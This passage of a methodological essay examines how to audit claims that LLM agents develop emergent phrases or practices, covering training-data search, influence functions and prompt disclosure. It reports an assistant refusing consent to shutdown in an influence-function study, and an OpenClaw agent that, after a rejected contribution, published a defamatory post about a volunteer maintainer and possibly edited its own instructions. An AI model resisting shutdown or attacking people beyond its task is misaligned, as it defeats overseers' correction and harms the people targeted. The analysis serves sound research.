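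The other objection is that the models have already learned how such games go. Barrie and Törnberg tested whether fourteen models could recognise a coordination game. They asked each one ten times, had GPT-4.1 classify the answers, and checked its classifications by hand. Most of the models could recognise the game when asked, but that doesn't show that this knowledge influenced how the agents played.

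Recognition is common in other simulations too. In *The PIMMUR Principles*, six recent models identified the experiment behind a prompt in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot. The paper attributes the increase to more capable models. That may be right, but the experiments also differed, since the pilot covered 39 papers and the full audit covered 576 studies.

The reply's strongest evidence comes from the original experiments, in which the researchers programmed some agents to play the losing letter at every turn. These agents could overturn an established convention if they made up a large enough share of the population, which ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that agents reproducing a scripted ending would have stuck with the established letter.

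This is a good argument against the idea that the agents recalled an outcome, but a much weaker one against the idea that they recalled a rule. An agent that has learned to repeat what works and drop what fails will also give way to a stubborn minority if it meets that minority often enough. Barrie and Törnberg point out that people, too, can learn such rules from research, since economics students are more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games.

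### Whether an experiment could separate the explanations

Two explanations are observationally equivalent when they predict the same data, so whether they are equivalent depends on which data someone collects. If the only result is that the population agreed, learned and remembered conventions look the same, but other measurements could still distinguish them.

Barrie and Törnberg suggest several experiments. Researchers could invent a game that no training text describes, or control the training data. They could also use sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret, or measure how predictable the prompt is to the model. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game would work, and consider the problem intractable without strict control over the training data, but they don't rule out an experiment that could settle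 it.

In the abstract they posted in May 2025, Barrie and Törnberg say that data leakage explains the results better, and also that the behaviour is "indistinguishable from memorization". These claims conflict, because results that fit both explanations equally well can't favour one of them.

*When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) later removed the explicit rewards from the game, and 24 GPT-4o agents with three labels to choose from still moved towards one label. Agreement therefore doesn't require the payoff rules, which GPT-4.1 had cited when it recognised the original game. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) placed agents on eight different networks and varied the number of past interactions available to them. An agent given only its own history can't recite the outcome for a network it has no information about, so a difference between networks would have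 to come from the interaction.

In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models* (2026), five agents coined names for five unfamiliar images, and the experimenters supplied none of the words. Early rounds produced many competing words and mostly failed, but by the end of 200 rounds, the agents shared one word for each image. The words themselves are good candidates for emergence, but the agents' convergence on shared names is not, because agreeing on names was the object of the game.

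The most direct test would compare two small models trained on the same text, except that one would see no game theory or research on conventions. If populations of that model still agreed, their agreement wouldn't depend on training on that literature. Neither side reports such an experiment, and Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that it is difficult to test conclusively whether a prompt overrides what a model already knows. A population's choice of one letter over another meets their definition of emergence, but the stronger claim that training data didn't supply the behaviour remains unproven.

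### Searching the training text

An investigator with access to a model's training data can search it for the phrase. Reading trillions of tokens would take far too long, so tools such as OLMoTrace sort every position in the corpus in advance by the words that follow it. This puts all the occurrences of "the tally holds" next to each other. A search can then discard half of the remaining list at each step, and finds them in a little over 40 steps even with 4.6 trillion tokens.

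Liu and colleagues report that OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds to process an answer of about 450 tokens. It searches both pretraining and fine-tuning data, and shows up to ten documents for each match it keeps. GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance to the answer at 1.82 out of 3 on average, so even the best match may be only loosely related.

A phrase can also be predictable from the corpus without appearing there in full. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives a formula for this, the infini-gram probability:

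P(next word) = count(longest earlier run + next word) / count(longest earlier run)

A word's "longest earlier run" is the longest stretch of text that ends just before the word and also occurs somewhere in the corpus. Suppose an agent says "the harbour knows that the tally holds", and the longest earlier run for "holds" is "that the tally". If that run occurs 40 times in the corpus and "holds" follows it twice, the probability of "holds" is 5%. The ending would then be fairly ordinary, even though the full sentence doesn't appear in the corpus.

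Exact search fails when the model changes a few words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many documents shared. A story with new character names would presumably cause the same problem. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool for trillion-token corpora that also finds matches with inserted words, deleted words or words of similar meaning, so it could connect "the tally holds" with "the count still holds".

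None of these searches would have found the reward behind the goblins, because a reward is a score computed during training, not a document. Searching pretraining text for "goblin" would have turned up a lot of fantasy fiction. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 was more revealing, but OpenAI hasn't released it.

### Influence functions

Text search finds documents that resemble the output. Influence functions estimate something closer to a cause, namely how the model's output would change if a particular document had a little more weight in training. The usual approximation is

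influence ≈ −gₚᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d describes how the model's error on the document would change with a small adjustment to each parameter, and gₚ does the same for the log-probability of the phrase. H, the Hessian, describes how the overall training error curves around the current parameters, which accounts for how much each adjustment would raise the error on the rest of the data. A positive result means the document made the phrase more likely.

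A full H for a model with 52 billion parameters would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC to apply the method to a model of that size. In one test directly relevant to role-play, a human tells an AI assistant that an experiment is over and asks for its consent to a shutdown. The assistant refuses, saying that it enjoys living and learning.

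For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with the departing crew. Another described a man near death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the assistant's answer but had the same theme of wanting to survive. For an 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies, and another was about a government coalition in Israel.

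The results fit the account in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that training text gives a model a stock of characters, including the rogue AI that protects itself. But Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the pretraining data. They also analysed pretrained models, whereas a fine-tuned assistant had written the refusal, so their analysis did not cover any contribution from fine-tuning. Influence was spread over many passages, and no single story accounts for the plea. They warn that, in neural networks, influence functions are a poor match for the effect of actually changing the training data.

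*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites recent studies in which the estimates still corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Checking an estimate properly requires retraining the model. For *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which uses influence functions to study how models learn grammar, the retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

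Training data attribution methods have become easier to use, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) provides a software library for applying them to large models. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that these methods are distinctively useful for explanation, which is also what someone tracing a phrase wants from them. But *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim. An investigator should therefore choose the method before seeing its results and report any others they tried.

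### Models with private training data

Outsiders can't run these searches on most commercial models. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of ways to track training data, also lists limited access to models' architectures and parameters as an obstacle. Influence functions need both the parameters and the documents. A search of a public corpus can show that a phrase was in use before the model was trained, but finding nothing there doesn't rule out private data as the source.

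Outsiders can test for a habit by giving the model unrelated tasks, with no character sheet and as little system prompt as the service allows, and counting how often the phrase appears. LMArena, a leaderboard where users compare anonymous models, provided a similar test for GPT-5.5. According to Mint, LMArena saw more goblins, gremlins and trolls from the model and had not instructed it to avoid them. Mint concludes that the problem lay purely in the new models. OpenAI's own investigation supports this, though the conclusion is slightly too strong because the users' questions also varied.

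Running the same role-play on an earlier version of the model and on another company's model helps narrow down the source. If "goblin" appears only with GPT-5.5, something specific to that model is responsible. If every model produces it, the cause may be the prompt or text that all of them learned from, and an ablation can test whether it was the prompt. Neither comparison can show whether a reward or a fine-tuning example caused the phrase. OpenAI needed its own training records to determine that for the goblins.

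## Accounts that changed once the instructions were read

People outside a company like OpenAI who see strange output usually have to wait for whoever set up the model to publish its instructions, and by then an explanation may already have spread.

### An agent attacks a software maintainer

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the account's profile, which hinted that it ran on OpenClaw. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wants every contribution to have a human behind it who understands the code. The agent then posted an article of about 1,100 words on its blog, accusing him of prejudice and of protecting "his little fiefdom".

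In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that "more than likely there was no human telling the AI to do this". He hadn't seen the agent's SOUL.md, and he asked its owner for the file and the name of the model.

Over the next few days, Shambaugh considered two explanations. A person might have told the agent to retaliate, either in a message or in SOUL.md. Or the attack might have resulted from ordinary instructions such as "have opinions" and "be resourceful before asking", perhaps after the agent itself had edited SOUL.md.

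Shambaugh also charted the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts the project. The agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack article eight hours in, which he took as good evidence that it was running autonomously. It probably was, but the activity pattern, like the posting times on Moltbook, doesn't show whose idea the article was, because the operator could have messaged the agent at any hour.

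The operator then came forward anonymously and published the SOUL.md. Some of its lines are adapted from OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template*, and others are new.

| Line in the agent's file | Closest line in the template | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| "Your a scientific programming God!" | "You're becoming someone." | Insisted that nothing was wrong with its code |
| "Have strong opinions." | "Have opinions." | Stated guesses about Shambaugh's motives as fact |
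| "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you." | None | Listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned |
| "Brevity is mandatory." | "Concise when needed, thorough when it matters." | Wrote about 1,100 words |
| "Don't be an asshole." | None | Denounced a volunteer by name |

Shambaugh finds it easy to see how a file like this could lead to the attack. The first three lines support his view, but the last two count against it, and in a file with this many instructions, a reader who already knows the outcome can usually find one that fits. The file matches the attack in attitude, but it shares no distinctive phrase with the passages he quotes and doesn't mention gatekeeping, prejudice or discrimination.

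A missing line may matter as much as the added ones. The template includes an instruction to check before taking public actions that nobody asked for. Another copy, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md*, has an instruction to be careful with "anything public". The agent's file has no such caution. Both copies are later than the attack and their wording differs, so the February template may not have had one either. If it did, searching the agent's file for suspicious words would not have revealed the deletion.

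The operator's other instructions explain the form of the attack better than SOUL.md does. The operator had told the agent to set up a website, blog frequently about its work and document its dealings on GitHub. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". So the agent was already supposed to write in public about exchanges like this one without asking first. None of the disclosed instructions called for researching a maintainer and attacking his character.

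Shambaugh now estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The evidence behind these estimates has gaps. The SOUL.md on the agent's blog matches the operator's copy except for the last few lines, but the operator could also post to that blog, so the two copies aren't independent. The operator also rotated between models from several companies and hasn't identified the one that wrote the attack.

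It is also unclear who wrote the file. "Your a" and "1st ammendment" look like human typing, while other lines read like a model's prose. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" or "Champion Free Speech" appeared, and the agent had permission to edit the file. If the agent added "Don't stand down" a week before the attack, that line was its own output before it became part of the prompt for the attack. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a documented case of personality drift through self-editing. That is a stronger claim than Shambaugh's own account, which treats self-editing only as a possibility.

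A narrower version of the original claim therefore still holds. The agent probably chose this target and this line of attack without a direct order, but its instructions told it to push back, to blog about its GitHub dealings and to respond without asking. Shambaugh had also suggested that the behaviour might have emerged from "innocuous starting instructions", which no longer fits what is known about the file. He rightly calls the file unremarkable in that it contains no trick for getting around a model's safety training, but he also says that it was "primed for drama".

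An experimenter could test this on a private copy of the project with an invented maintainer. Agents would receive the same rejection while running with the published file, the default file, or the published file without "Don't stand down". The original model is unknown, so the experimenter would repeat the test on several models.

That test needs the exact wording from the file, because news reports can misquote it. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* puts "don't back down" in quotation marks in its summary, but the file it reprints further down has "Don't stand down". Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it attributed AI-generated quotations to Shambaugh.

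### Claude's missing copyedits

In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the writer and researcher Gwern Branwen recalls a user who complained that Claude 4 models couldn't offer even simple grammar corrections on his blog posts. Branwen doubted this, investigated, and found that the user had pasted an old system prompt written for ChatGPT into Claude, which was making Claude say almost nothing.

The user accurately described what they saw but was wrong about the cause. Branwen doesn't print the old prompt or report how well Claude edited without it, so the case is little evidence of how well Claude copyedits. It does show that people can carry a prompt from one product to another and keep using it after the model it was written for has been replaced.

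Branwen tests his new prompts by having the model write a short story called "How My Aunt Became Ming the Merciless" and checking it for obvious damage. He wishes he had a better benchmark, and one story per prompt would miss most problems.

Branwen's examples also show why a system prompt alone may not be enough to trace a phrase. A story by Google's Gemini and a later one by OpenAI's GPT-5 both have an Aunt Martha with a Philco radio, a postman who falls on the lawn holding his ears, and ominous shadows in the parlour. None of these details are in the system prompts he prints or in GPT-5's first attempt. The two models are unlikely to have invented so many of the same details separately, so Branwen probably gave GPT-5 the earlier story or an outline of it while revising, but he prints only the system prompts and the results.

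### How far to revise a claim

The right revision depends on which part of the claim the planted material explains.

If the prompt explains everything that made a claim interesting, the claim should be withdrawn. Ikeda and Ishikawa withdrew their explanation of Lita's stock phrases after finding those phrases in their own prompt. The complaint about Claude's copyediting should also be withdrawn, at least as a complaint about Claude.

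If only the words were planted, the claim of emergence can be limited to practice or spread. "My human" on Moltbook is a poor example of invented vocabulary, but what agents chose to write about their owners is still worth studying. The narrower claim needs its own evidence, because showing that the wording was planted doesn't show that the practice was emergent.

When a real and interesting behaviour depends on an instruction, the claim should name that instruction so that another researcher can test it. For example, "Grok's agents turned violent" becomes "Grok's Anchor, whose role recommended physical confrontations, threw punches on the first day".

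The claim can stand unchanged if the seed material, the operator's messages and the model's usual habits don't explain the behaviour, and the behaviour persists when the likely cues are removed. The goblin case showed that a clean prompt alone is not enough to support the claim.

### Are planted words only a starting point?

Some researchers don't see a problem with a prompt that pushes agents towards a result. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that their naming-game prompt rewards local agreement by design, and that agents can naturally infer from it that they should repeat a successful choice. But they argue that the agents still have to adapt to what the others do, and that the strength and direction of the group's bias differ between models.

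That last fact shows that the prompt alone doesn't determine the result, but the models also differ in their training, so it doesn't show that interaction explains the rest of the result. Better evidence for the effect of interaction is that populations developed preferences that agents without any history didn't have.

The opposing view is that a result steered by its starting text is weak evidence of what the model tends to do. An experiment by Wilson and colleagues gives this view some support. They ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Four agents differed from a default agent only in SOUL.md, and all five ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Oracle", told to speak rarely, averaged 9.3 words per post or comment, while "Explainer" averaged 261.5 and the default agent 91.9. "Contrarian" used disagreement phrases about three times as often per sentence as the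 default agent. Someone who read only Contrarian's posts could easily conclude that Gemini itself tends to disagree.

Changing the model instead, while keeping the default personality file, gave average post lengths between 91.9 and 215.9 words. Wilson and colleagues conclude that the personality file is the dominant influence. That was true of these files, at least for length, but an instruction to speak rarely is bound to produce short posts, and milder files would have produced a smaller range. Each version also had only one agent.

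The messages that woke the agents also differed. The default agent and the agents testing personalities were told to "engage per your SOUL.md personality", while the four agents on other models were told only to "engage with the platform". The comparison between Gemini and the other models therefore varies the instruction as well as the model.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because one is mainly about groups and the other about models. A practice is evidence of something new in the group if it appears only when agents can exchange messages, or if it continues after an experimenter swaps the planted words. The evidence is stronger if people who have read only the starting text can't predict the practice. If a single agent produces the same practice alone, or the practice disappears when one sentence is removed from the starting text, then that text explains more of the behaviour.

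The second view is right that a claim about a model's own tendencies needs more evidence. Szeider infers stable tendencies from his agents' consistency across runs, and thinks they probably reflect training data and architecture, but all his runs used the same prompt. The behaviour needs to recur under prompts that differ in content as well as phrasing. Even OpenClaw's default file isn't neutral, since it instructs every new agent to have opinions. One alternative prompt is probably too few, given how easily small design changes altered the results in TRAILS.

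### The verdict on the harbour town

The observer's original report was that five agents left to themselves had developed an emergent ritual, greeting one another with "the tally holds". After the search and the reruns, a defensible version, with the run counts attached, would be:

*Five agents running on the same model adopted a fixed greeting in most runs, with or without the clause about the tally. Nothing in the seed material mentions greetings. The word "tally" came from the keeper's sheet, since the greetings switched to "ledger" when the sheet did. In the original transcript, the other four agents probably picked up "tally" from messages.*

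The claim that the wording emerged no longer stands, except for the combination of the two words. "Holds" matches the setting text, but nobody has tested replacing it there, so that text is only its probable source. The claim that the practice emerged stands provisionally. The word "ritual" should also be dropped, because the experiment counted repeated opening phrases, and agents can repeat a phrase that means nothing to them.

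If five agents in an accounting office settle on a fixed greeting just as often, the habit is common to the model's group conversations and has little to do with the town. The claim about spread still needs the test that blocks the keeper's messages.

### The order of an audit

Some steps have to come early because the evidence disappears, and the cheap ones should come before the expensive ones.

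1. Write down the claim before reading the prompt. Separate wording, practice and spread, and decide what would count as an instance of each. Otherwise it is too easy to find a line that seems to explain the behaviour, as with MJ Rathbun's file.
2. Save everything the model could read, as it stood at the time. For an OpenClaw agent, *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists AGENTS.md for operating rules, SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, TOOLS.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md, among others. A new agent also gets a BOOTSTRAP.md, with instructions to delete it after the first run, so that file may survive only in a backup. OpenClaw by default cuts off any file after 20,000 characters, so a line near the end of a long one may never have reached the model.
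3. Find the first use of the phrase in the logs, including private notes and the operator's messages.
4. Search the saved material for the phrase, its parts and its close variants. Look for a sentence known to be there as well, to check that the search works. Compare edited files with their defaults to find deletions.
5. Count the phrase in the same model's unrelated writing, and try other models. This can expose a habit from training before anyone pays for reruns.
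6. Rerun the set-up with the suspect words swapped, then deleted, and with an unrelated edit as a control. Block messages between agents if the claim is about spread.
7. Rewrite the claim to match the results, and put the change where readers of the original will see it.

An audit can stop early if, for example, step four reveals an instruction to greet people with "the tally holds". There is then little point in paying for 250 runs to defend the claim that the agents invented the phrase.

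### What a report should disclose

Wilson and colleagues printed the messages that woke their agents, and that is the only reason a reader can spot the mismatch between the experiments. A report that calls a phrase or practice emergent should let readers make the same kind of check. It should include:

- The full prompts, including user messages, tool names and tool descriptions, as well as the system prompt. Character sheets and instruction files belong here too.
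- Memory files and summaries as they stood before the phrase first appeared, with the edit history of any file the agent could change. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet's system prompt went from 269 words to 371 and eventually to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The second version had explicitly allowed it to be funny. Someone who read only the last version would find no trace of that permission.
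- The exact model version and settings for each run, and the time of any change of model.
- The number of runs, and how many showed the behaviour under the definition chosen beforehand.
- Discarded runs, with the reasons. If a greeting appears by chance in 2% of runs, an experimenter who makes 50 runs has about a 64% chance of getting at least one good transcript to show people.
- Every human intervention, however small. "Respond how you want" is only four words, but it tells an agent that nobody will check the reply.

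Private details in memory files may have to come out, in which case the report should mark each cut and describe what it removed.

When a prompt is hidden, an outside investigator has to rely on what its owner discloses. Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to run MJ Rathbun to prove it by posting a unique key from one of the agent's accounts. The key would prove that the person controlled the account, but not that the prompt file they disclosed was genuine or complete. A dated backup from before the incident would be better evidence. If the owner discloses nothing, the report should list the prompt as unknown and leave open whether the phrase was planted.
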